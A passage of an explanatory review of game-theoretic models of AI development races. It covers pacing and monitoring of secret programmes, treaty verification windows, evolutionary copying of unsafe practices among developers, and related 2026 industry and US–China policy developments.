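The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

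The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Gan therefore concludes that it will not slow the race, because a lab would still gain as much from a month's lead. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this. The audits could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety research, but the labs would respond by going faster. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4.1 percent. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but the faster race would raise it to 66 percent.

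This conclusion follows largely from how Gan models safety. The labs choose their speed but not their safety share, and no auditor can delay their research. The accord, by contrast, requires companies to fix any problems auditors find, so if the repairs take months, the audits will slow development even without a speed limit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer on the day of the signing that his company was pacing itself, which sometimes meant not training a model. The day before, it had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, though delaying a release does not necessarily slow research.

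Gan also argues that a voluntary promise to go slower would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it. But the labs in Gan's model choose their research share once and cannot react when a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, and the prospect of a rival racing again can be enough to keep them at a safe pace, provided they can see what the others are doing. The accord does little to help them see this, because it does not require companies to publish their audit results.

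## Monitoring, trust and agreements to slow down

A developer that hides its progress can race while appearing to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. But real companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and a state could hide a whole programme. An agreement to slow down therefore depends on how soon the other side would notice a breach and whether it could respond in time.

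### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy by assuming that each firm deploys a model a fixed time *L* after building it. Until then, the rival cannot see the model, and the model brings neither profit nor danger. Both firms start out pacing, and each plans to race as soon as it sees that the other has started racing. The first firm to race therefore does so for a time *L* before its rival reacts, which gives it a capability lead of *L*(1 − *g*). It keeps this lead for good because both firms then move at full speed.

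The earlier example had α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with a constant hazard λ above the safety threshold. As long as the rival's deployed models keep pacing, the value of the cheating firm's profits, after discounting and the risk of catastrophe, shrinks at rate *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ = 1.5 + λ. Once both race, it shrinks at rate *b* = *r* − α + β + λ = 2 + λ. Adding up the two phases gives the value of cheating:

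*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*.

With no lag this is 1/*b*, the value of joint racing. As the lag grows it approaches 1/*a*, the value of racing against a rival that never reacts. Pacing is worth 0.40, so the longest lag at which pacing survives is the one that makes *B*(*L*) equal to 0.40:

*L*\* = (1/*a*) ln[(1/*a* − 1/*b*)/(1/*a* − 0.40)].

At a hazard of 0.7, 1/*a* is 0.4545 and 1/*b* is 0.3704, so *L*\* = ln(0.0842/0.0545)/2.2, or about 0.20 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, *L*\* = ln(0.0718/0.0167)/2.4, or about 0.61. Pacing can therefore work with more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. At a hazard of 1 or more, the lag doesn't matter, because racing is worth at most 0.40 even against a rival that never reacts. At a hazard below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is.

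The length of 0.20 time units depends on the scale. If *r* stands for 10 percent a year, 0.20 units is about six years, but profits then take 21 years to double even when both firms race. If profits doubled every year, 0.20 units would be about three and a half months, but the discount rate would be absurdly high. The example therefore shows how the limit varies with the hazard, but it doesn't estimate how many months of secrecy real companies could tolerate. It also leaves out accidents with models that a company uses only internally.

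### Delayed news and doubtful rivals

*Racing to Ruin* models a different kind of delay, the random time it takes a firm to learn that its rival has stopped. Firms stop permanently, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If one firm stops, it loses profits to its rival, which keeps advancing until it learns of the stop, and the danger continues in the meantime.

In the main example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at rate 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. If the discount rate is annual, racing carries a 63 percent chance of catastrophe each year. For each unit of current annual profit, a firm gets 10 if both firms stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops now and its rival races forever.

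Suppose first that each firm knows the other is rational. If the average delay is less than 15 years, stopping first is better than racing forever, and both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may hold out for a while, but they gain little by doing so when news of a stop arrives quickly. If the average delay is longer than 15 years, there are still equilibria in which both firms stop, but there is also one in which neither ever does and a catastrophe is certain.

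Now suppose a firm thinks its rival is rational with probability *p* and otherwise will never stop. The paper calls the second type "crazy", but a rival that thought the danger negligible would behave the same way. Rational firms can stop in two ways, and faster news affects the two ways in opposite directions.

Firms can stop together at an agreed moment, but each is then tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Against a rational rival, waiting for proof has a payoff of 4.6 if the average delay is three years and 8.9 if it is three months, compared with 10 for stopping as agreed. Firms lose less by waiting when proof arrives sooner, so they need more trust to stop without it.

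Alternatively, one firm can stop first and count on the other to follow. Against a rational rival, this is worth 2.6 with a three-year delay and 7.7 with a three-month delay. Here faster news helps, because the firm is exposed for less time. If *W* is the value of waiting for proof and *F* the value of stopping first, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) must be at least

(1.18 − 0.74)/(10 − *W*) to stop together, and
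(1.18 − 0.74)/(*F* − 1.18) to stop first.

In terms of *p*, this gives:

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 3 months | 29% | 6% |

With a three-year delay, the outcome depends on which of three ranges trust falls in. Below 7.5 percent, firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. Between 7.5 and 24 percent, rational firms may stop at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. Above 24 percent, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival would otherwise be likely to hold out, which limits the probability that two rational firms race forever. That probability is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds, so doubling the actual odds cuts the limit to a quarter. With delays shorter than about 13 months, the middle range disappears.

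A firm that gives its rival an 8.3 percent chance of being rational is in the middle zone when the monitoring delay is three years, and it can stop together with a rational rival. Once the delay falls below about 2.3 years, waiting for proof becomes too attractive and every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore make things worse, while a large one helps. Even with instant news, the guarantee at this level of trust is weak, since the probability that two rational firms race forever can still be as high as 30 percent.

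The trust levels in the table are low because the danger is extreme, which makes a joint stop worth more than eight times as much as a race. At a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, with a one-year delay, the required trust rises to 58 percent for stopping together and 25 percent for stopping first. Whether a stop is permanent also matters, because a firm that can resume development loses less by trusting the wrong rival.

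### Gan's agreement clock

States that pause together face a further problem: the time they have to answer a breach can shrink even if both comply. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has discovered. Diffusion closes about 11 percent of the gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, there is less and less left to pick up, so the follower needs 12 months to draw level, not six. For a gap *G*, a diffusion rate δ and a constant research speed *a*, the catch-up time is

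*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*).

If both states pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader must discover this and restart before the follower draws level. The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later closes the gap faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

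A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. In Gan's example, a state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both states pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances while its rival stays paused, 1.0 if both race openly, and 0.6 if it stays paused while its rival advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other state restarts, because 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the cheater also gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught is *q*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, so a 32 percent chance is enough to deter it.

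If inspectors make *m* findings a month on average, they catch a cheater within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence then requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

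| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Cost of monitoring | Payoff from pausing, after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both states would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for them. The agreement ends even though neither state has cheated and the follower has not gained on the leader.

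Cheaper monitoring makes the agreement last longer. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation holds through month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. At double the cost, the agreement never starts. The leader's speed of response also matters. If it needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation holds only to month 10.9.

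The states can also agree to do the same amount of safety research during the pause, and verify that too. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third. The pause then becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

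All these dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence to guide them. Gan describes the dates as boundaries for the stated inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is less arbitrary, since it follows from the growth of computing power. A shrinking window is a problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. If an agreement also stopped the stock of chips from growing, the window would stop shrinking.

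### When the clock starts too late or never

Evenly matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original monitoring cost. Between states of equal capability, a cheater is ahead immediately, so cooperation depends on how large a lead is decisive. It can last to month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never starts if six months is enough.

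Gan also assumes that the follower gains something important by overtaking the paused leader. But in the simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months and then restarts still completes the takeoff period first, because the follower has nobody left to learn from once it is ahead. How serious the threat from a secret advance is therefore depends on what a state can do with a temporary lead.

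Deterrence is also modest. A 32 percent chance of being caught makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheats anyway goes undetected about two times in three. To reduce this to one time in ten, each state would have to spend 5.2 on monitoring even at the start of the pause, more than three times its gain from the agreement.

A greater danger does not always make the agreement easier to keep. The payoffs are based on a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in an open race, but the simulation that supplies the catch-up times puts it at 80 percent. At that level, a leader that discovers a breach would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. About six months of safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much safer technology, for which the risk in a race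 is 28 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but the states gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

The benefit of a long pause also depends on what happens afterwards. In the simulation, a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk from 80 to 7 percent if the first state to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from both programmes, for example by intervening against the other state. If both states carry on to the end, the risk is still 79 percent.

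### What inspectors reveal

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that would assure each side that the other is complying can itself threaten security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn its location, its defences and its researchers' methods. A rival considering sabotage would value the location and defences, and one trying to catch up would value the methods.

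Leaks of this kind would shorten the response window that inspections are meant to protect. In Gan's formula, with a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lead, a 10 percent change in the speed of diffusion changes the catch-up time by about 0.6 months. In the full simulation, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. States therefore have reason to prefer inspections that reveal how much computing power a rival uses but as little as possible about its methods.

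Companies face a milder form of the same trade-off. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal measurements of its models, hoping to establish shared safety standards. He said publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared measures outweighed that concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

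### From calls for pacing to limits

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warned government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits.

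*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki proposed perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity therefore means better prediction. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone.

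On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI extended this to a general principle. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that the model's threshold rises on its own and its firms observe capability directly. Under OpenAI's proposal, somebody would have to judge that safety had advanced far enough, and companies would observe only a proxy for capability.

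The choice of proxy drew objections within days. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He considers the measure an excellent research tool, but thinks a pacing system could not rely on such a limit without compensating for its weaknesses.

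Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests how much progress a perplexity limit could miss. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the most advanced open models (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and companies bound by a limit would probably put more effort into the other stages of training. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, firms could then obey the limit and still pull ahead of safety if safety advances at less than half of racing speed.

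### Evaluators inside the labs

Someone also has to check that a limit is being kept before a model is released. To shorten the lag *L*, Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that follows a company's internal research. They name METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

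In the model, the lag lasts until the rival learns of the progress, so an evaluator who sees a breach on the first day but reports it six months later shortens the lag very little. Delays and redactions protect a company's secrets, so security and monitoring conflict here too. As a compromise, evaluators could quickly tell other companies whether a lab has crossed an agreed limit, without telling them how.

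*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason to be cautious about partial improvements in monitoring. When companies are supposed to stop together at a common limit but trust is low, moderately fast news can tempt each company to wait until the others have stopped. The temptation is weaker if companies can resume as soon as a rival crosses the limit, as in Fudenberg and Koh's later model. In that model, a shorter lag in news never makes pacing harder.

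### Talks between the United States and China

Governments are much further from a verifiable agreement. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails. According to the Chinese account of his talks with Trump, Xi Jinping said that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Reuters reported that the next round of dialogue would take place in November (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*).

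The mood changed within a week. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2 October 2026) reports the president's refusal and the voluntary accord he had just announced with American companies.

Governments can use a communication channel to ask about a suspicious event or warn of an accident, which may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the channel cannot reveal a secret programme. The agreement that Gan models would need declared data centres, records that inspectors can audit and a plan for restarting quickly after a breach. Even if both governments wanted a pause, they would have to set up much of this before the pause began, because the response window is longest at the start.

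## Developers who copy one another, in populations and networks

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model plan for every move their rivals might make. A company with less foresight may copy a competitor that seems to be doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who choose their safety practices this way. In the model, carelessness spreads through the whole population over a wide range of risk levels, even though all the developers would earn more if everyone were careful.

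### The race game and the copying rule

Pairs of developers from a well-mixed population race each other. A safe developer pays a cost *c* for precautions and advances at speed 1, which finishes the race in *W* rounds. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances at speed *s* > 1. In each round, the two share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and the two split it if they tie. With probability *p*, an unsafe developer suffers a catastrophe, which in this model means losing everything it has earned in the race.

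Han and colleagues mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000. In a race of 100 rounds, a developer's average payoff per round is then:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − *p*) | 77 × (1 − *p*) |

Two safe developers each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 a round from the market, plus 50 a round from half the prize. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 2.4 a round from the market. It also finishes in two thirds of the time, so the whole prize adds 150 a round instead of the 100 it would add at the safe developer's pace.

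From time to time, a developer with average payoff *f*₁ looks at another with average payoff *f*₂ and copies its strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(*f*₂ − *f*₁))).

β is the strength of selection. At β = 0.1, a developer has a 50 percent chance of copying another that earns the same amount, a 73 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 more, and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 less. As β approaches zero, the chance approaches 50 percent regardless of earnings. When β is very large, developers copy anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less.

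### The dilemma zone

In a short race with a large prize, market income hardly matters. If everyone is safe, each developer earns about *B*/(2*W*) per round. If everyone is unsafe, each earns (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*). Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

To find out which strategy spreads, Han and colleagues compare two probabilities: that a single safe developer ends up converting an unsafe population, and that a single unsafe developer ends up converting a safe one. As a strategy spreads from one developer to all of them, it meets both kinds of rival equally often on average. Copying therefore favours safety if the two payoffs in the safe row of the table add up to more than the two in the unsafe row. Counting only the prize, this means

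*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/(2*W*)), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

At *s* = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and also earns the developers more. Above 78 percent, safety spreads and earns them more. The dilemma zone is between these boundaries, where developers would earn more if all were safe, but copying leads them to be unsafe. Han and colleagues see a case for regulating short races only in this zone. If unsafe developers are three times as fast as safe ones (*s* = 3), the zone shifts up to 67 to 89 percent.

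The dilemma zone contains two of the games described earlier. Up to a risk of about 67 percent, a developer gets a higher payoff from being unsafe whatever its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, a developer does best by being safe if its rival is safe, and the race becomes a stag hunt. But at a risk of 70 percent, safe developers still get lower payoffs than unsafe ones unless they make up about 81 percent of the population. The required share does not fall to half until the risk reaches 78 percent.

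With more competitors in each race, the lower boundary stays at 33 percent, but the upper boundary rises to 88 percent with three developers and 94 percent with five. A single unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer.

The lower boundary depends on whether payoffs are averaged per round or totalled over one race. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones and run an additional risk, so they can do better only because they finish sooner. Averaging per round treats them as if they could start another race immediately. If only the total mattered, the boundaries would be 0 and 67 percent, and the group would not gain from being unsafe at any level of risk.

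### Long races

If the race lasts a million rounds, almost all of a developer's payoff comes from market income rather than the prize. Each developer then earns 1 per round if all are safe and 2(1 − *p*) if all are unsafe, so safety is better for the group only if *p* is above 50 percent. In general, the threshold is 2*c*/*b*, the share of revenue spent on precautions. That share is half here, and if it were a tenth, the threshold would be 10 percent.

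Two other features of the model become important in long races. The first is a conditionally safe strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move, like tit for tat in repeated games. In a short race, this strategy does no better than unconditional safety. An unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round, and the conditional developer then matches the rival's speed but never catches up, so it loses the prize. Losing the prize hardly matters in a long race. The second feature is the chance in each round that customers discover a developer's unsafe practices, which leaves the developer with no market earnings for that round.

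The table shows the risk, in percent, above which each statement holds:

| | Short race | Long race, no exposure | Long race, 50% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is better for the group | 33 | 50 | 33 |
| Copying favours "always safe" over "always unsafe" | 78 | 64 | 0 |
| Copying favours "conditionally safe" over "always unsafe" | 78 | 25 | 17 |

In the last column, safe development spreads at any level of risk, but when the risk is below 33 percent, the developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. This reverses the dilemma of the short race, and Han and colleagues conclude that in that case regulators should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less.

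Without exposure, the reversed dilemma appears between 25 and 50 percent, but this depends on a questionable assumption. When a conditional developer faces an unsafe rival, only the rival can suffer a catastrophe, even though the conditional developer is also unsafe from the second round on. If the conditional developer ran the same risk, its boundary would rise from 25 to 50 percent and the reversed dilemma would disappear. Han and colleagues also get a boundary of 50 percent when they assume that a catastrophe wipes out both developers' earnings.

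Whether a race is short or long depends on the size of the prize per round compared with income during the race, not on the number of years. In 2023 Han expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take very long and self-driving cars to become safer than average drivers fairly soon. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of a takeoff lasting 9 to 18 months would put AGI closer to the short race, while large revenues from existing products push it toward the long race.

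### Who bears the catastrophe

Han and colleagues also let a catastrophe destroy part or all of the safe rival's earnings. This changes neither boundary in a short race, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has earned almost nothing. In this model a catastrophe can destroy only earnings from the race, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a losing team that isn't too hostile to the winner still has a lot to lose.

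The model also leaves out harm to the public, and including it would widen the dilemma zone. Suppose a catastrophe in a race between two unsafe developers also causes damage worth nine times the prize, spread evenly over everyone. Society would then be better off with safe development at any risk above 3.3 percent, instead of 33 percent. The upper boundary would stay at 78 percent, because developers copy whoever earns more than they do, and a loss that hits everyone equally doesn't change the differences in their earnings. For a similar reason, the severity of a shared catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, although the states in that model calculate instead of copying.

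The same point weakens the advice to encourage risk-taking in long races. "Better for the group" means the developers earn more, which can justify weaker monitoring only where a catastrophe would do little harm to outsiders.

### Selection strength and experimentation

The boundaries don't depend on β, but β determines how sharply behaviour changes at them. In a population of *Z* developers, let *D* be the sum of the two safe payoffs minus the sum of the two unsafe ones. A safe newcomer's chance of taking over, divided by an unsafe newcomer's chance, is about exp(β*ZD*/2). At a risk of 60 percent in the short race, *D* is about −40. With 100 developers, the ratio is e⁻²⁰⁰ at β = 0.1 and e⁻²⁰ at β = 0.01, so almost everyone is unsafe almost all the time. β would have to be about 0.0001 for the population to be safe 45 percent of the time. The ratios are this extreme because the prize is large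 and β multiplies the payoffs.

These calculations assume that developers try new strategies so rarely that each one has either taken over or died out before the next appears. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, drop this assumption in a smaller version of the game, with a prize of 100 and nine rounds on average. When selection is strong, the results hold for a wide range of mutation rates (how often a player switches strategy at random). With a very high rate, all strategies become about equally common. The people in their experiment behaved far less predictably than the sharp boundaries suggest. The values that best fit their behavior are a mutation rate of 5 percent and a β of 0.01, at which a player copies someone who earns 50 more only 62 percent of the time.

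The results also depend on which strategies the model includes. Fernández Domingos and Han add a player that is unsafe in the first round and then copies its rival. Against a player that is always safe, it gains a lead of half a step and keeps it to the end. The risk in this version is proportional to the share of unsafe rounds, so in a nine-round race, one unsafe round carries a risk of only 10 percent even if a player that is always unsafe faces a 90 percent risk. The added player's expected payoff is about 99, while two players that are always safe get 59 each. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the risk levels they study.

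When the maximum risk is 90 percent, the only equilibrium is the conditional strategy that starts out safe. A developer using it against an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and loses, which is safer because only winners can suffer the catastrophe. This result would not hold if the catastrophe also harmed the loser.

### Developers on a network

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) places the same game on networks. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. It races only against the developers it is linked to, adds up its payoffs from these races, and can copy only those same developers.

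They compare three arrangements:

- a well-mixed population of 100 developers
- a square lattice of 32 × 32 developers, each linked to its four nearest neighbours
- scale-free networks of 1,000 developers with four links each on average.

The scale-free networks grow one developer at a time. In one version, each newcomer links to two existing developers and is more likely to choose those that already have many links. In the other, each newcomer links to the two developers at the ends of a randomly chosen link, which produces many triangles of mutual neighbours. Every simulation starts with a random mix of strategies. On scale-free networks it runs for 10,000 generations, and in each generation every developer gets one chance on average to copy a neighbour. The results for these networks are averages over ten networks of each type, with 25 runs on each network.

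The lattice makes almost no difference. In short races, scale-free networks make unsafe development considerably rarer in much of the dilemma zone, especially if the networks contain many triangles, but they don't help near the zone's lower boundary. In long races, they lead to more unsafe development, mostly where unsafe development increases the developers' earnings but sometimes where it doesn't.

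The payoffs show why highly connected developers, or hubs, can spread safety. At a risk of 60 percent, an unsafe developer earns 61 from a safe neighbour and 31 from an unsafe one, and two safe neighbours earn 51 from each other. An unsafe hub with 40 links whose neighbours all start out safe earns about 2,440, so its neighbours copy it, and its payoff then falls to about 1,230. A safe hub of the same size whose neighbours copy it ends up with 2,040. If the two hubs are linked, the unsafe one will probably copy the safe one, and its neighbours will follow. Small unsafe developers can't reverse this process, since one with four links earns at most 244 and looks unsuccessful next to a hub.

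This explanation depends on adding up payoffs over all links. Per link, the small unsafe developer earns 61 and the safe hub only 51. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, the scale-free networks give nearly the same results as the lattice. Hubs therefore make a large difference only if their links earn them far more than everyone else and others copy them for it.

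Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers permanently safe, starting with those that have the most links. In the dilemma zone, converting the hubs makes many other developers safe, and also converting moderately connected developers adds little. In a long race, converting only the developer at the largest hub (0.1 percent of the population) is usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the group would earn more from taking risks. In a well-mixed population, by contrast, making 10 percent of developers permanently safe has very little effect on the rest.

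The results suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers. But the model's permanently safe hubs can't go bankrupt or lose their links, no matter how many races they lose. Even giving them enough money that their neighbours always wanted to copy them improved the results only slightly, and converting a small minority never removed the dilemma entirely.

### Do real developers behave like this?

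Few companies build the most capable AI systems, and most of them compete with all the others, so they resemble a small well-mixed population more than a scale-free network of 1,000 developers. A company that competes in many markets does resemble a hub, because it can win a separate prize in each. But if the race is for one decisive lead in general AI, there is only one prize, however many rivals a company has. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure what the real network looks like. The research they cite as evidence of its uneven structure includes studies of alliances between firms and of co-authorship among scientists. Those studies show who cooperates, and the network of competitors may look different.

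The evidence that people copy successful rivals is also weak. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) notes that there had been little to no evidence of such copying in repeated games on networks, although simulations often rely on it. (Lenaerts also co-authored the race game.) *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people who played a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice. People in experiments of this kind cooperate much less than the models predict.

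Experiments on uneven networks have had mixed results. According to *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation*, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues concluded from experiments that such networks do not favour cooperation when people play the prisoner's dilemma. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports that, in a game about dividing money, putting people with a strong preference for fairness in the positions with the most links led their neighbours to make fairer offers. This supports starting with the hubs, but it also suggests that an uneven network helps only if the right players occupy those positions.

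Companies may copy more deliberately than volunteers in an experiment, since they study their competitors closely. But developers in the model compare payoffs averaged over many races, which already include the catastrophes, while a real company sees only that a careless competitor has had no disaster so far. In the short race, that competitor appears to earn three times as much as a safe developer with a safe rival, however high the risk. By copying one another, companies can learn about accidents that happen often, but not about a catastrophe that can happen only once.

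### Cyberattack and defence

The same methods can describe AI-assisted hacking, where attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025) models attackers and defenders as two separate well-mixed populations, and finds that the most likely stable outcome is constant attack and constant defence. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) instead lets every agent play both roles. Each agent chooses whether to attack others and whether to defend itself, which gives four strategies.

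An attack costs *c*ₐ and brings a benefit *b*ₐ if it succeeds. If the target has defences, they stop the attack with probability *d*. Attacking a defended target therefore no longer pays when

*d* > 1 − *c*ₐ/*b*ₐ.

If an attack costs 45 percent of what a success would bring, defences must stop more than 55 percent of attacks to make them unprofitable. If AI reduced the cost to 20 percent, defences would have to stop more than 80 percent. Attacks on undefended targets are profitable in both cases. AI affects only such numbers in the model, so the model would apply equally well to hacking without AI.

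Bashir and colleagues compare a well-mixed population with a lattice on which each agent deals with four neighbours. In the well-mixed population, attackers coexist with peaceful defenders, who defend themselves without attacking, over a wide range of costs and defence strengths. On the lattice, the boundaries between strategies are sharp, and peaceful defenders take over in many more cases. They form clusters that grow at the attackers' expense. Bashir and colleagues conclude that organising defence locally can make computer networks more secure without additional incentives.

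But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links. The well-mixed population has 100 agents that compare average payoffs, while the lattice has 10,000 that compare total payoffs over four neighbours. Both differences make selection more decisive on the lattice, so they could partly explain why its boundaries are sharper.

A more serious problem is that the paper's printed payoff table does not match its own payoff rule. Under the rule, an agent's payoff is the average of what it earns as an attacker and as a defender. But in the table, an agent's result as a defender depends on whether its opponent has defences, so an agent gains nothing by defending itself. One reported result fits the table better than the rule. When attacks are costly and defences are strong, agents that neither attack nor defend take over the well-mixed population, although under the rule each would earn 0.5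 more per encounter by defending itself.

If the simulations used the printed table, defending oneself was in effect a favour to one's neighbours. Clusters of defenders would then do well on a lattice for the same reason that careful developers do well when they deal only with one another, and we would learn little about cybersecurity from the result. Rerunning the simulations with the stated rule would settle the question. Testing other networks, as Bashir and colleagues propose, would also help, because an attacker on the internet can often reach far more than four neighbours.

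## Penalties, liability and shared prizes

In most of these races, developers cut safety because they gain from it. Policies can change this incentive in several ways. A fine makes carelessness more expensive, a shared prize makes winning less valuable, and a tax on chips makes both speed and safety more expensive. Some of these measures make matters worse when they are too weak or fall on the wrong party.

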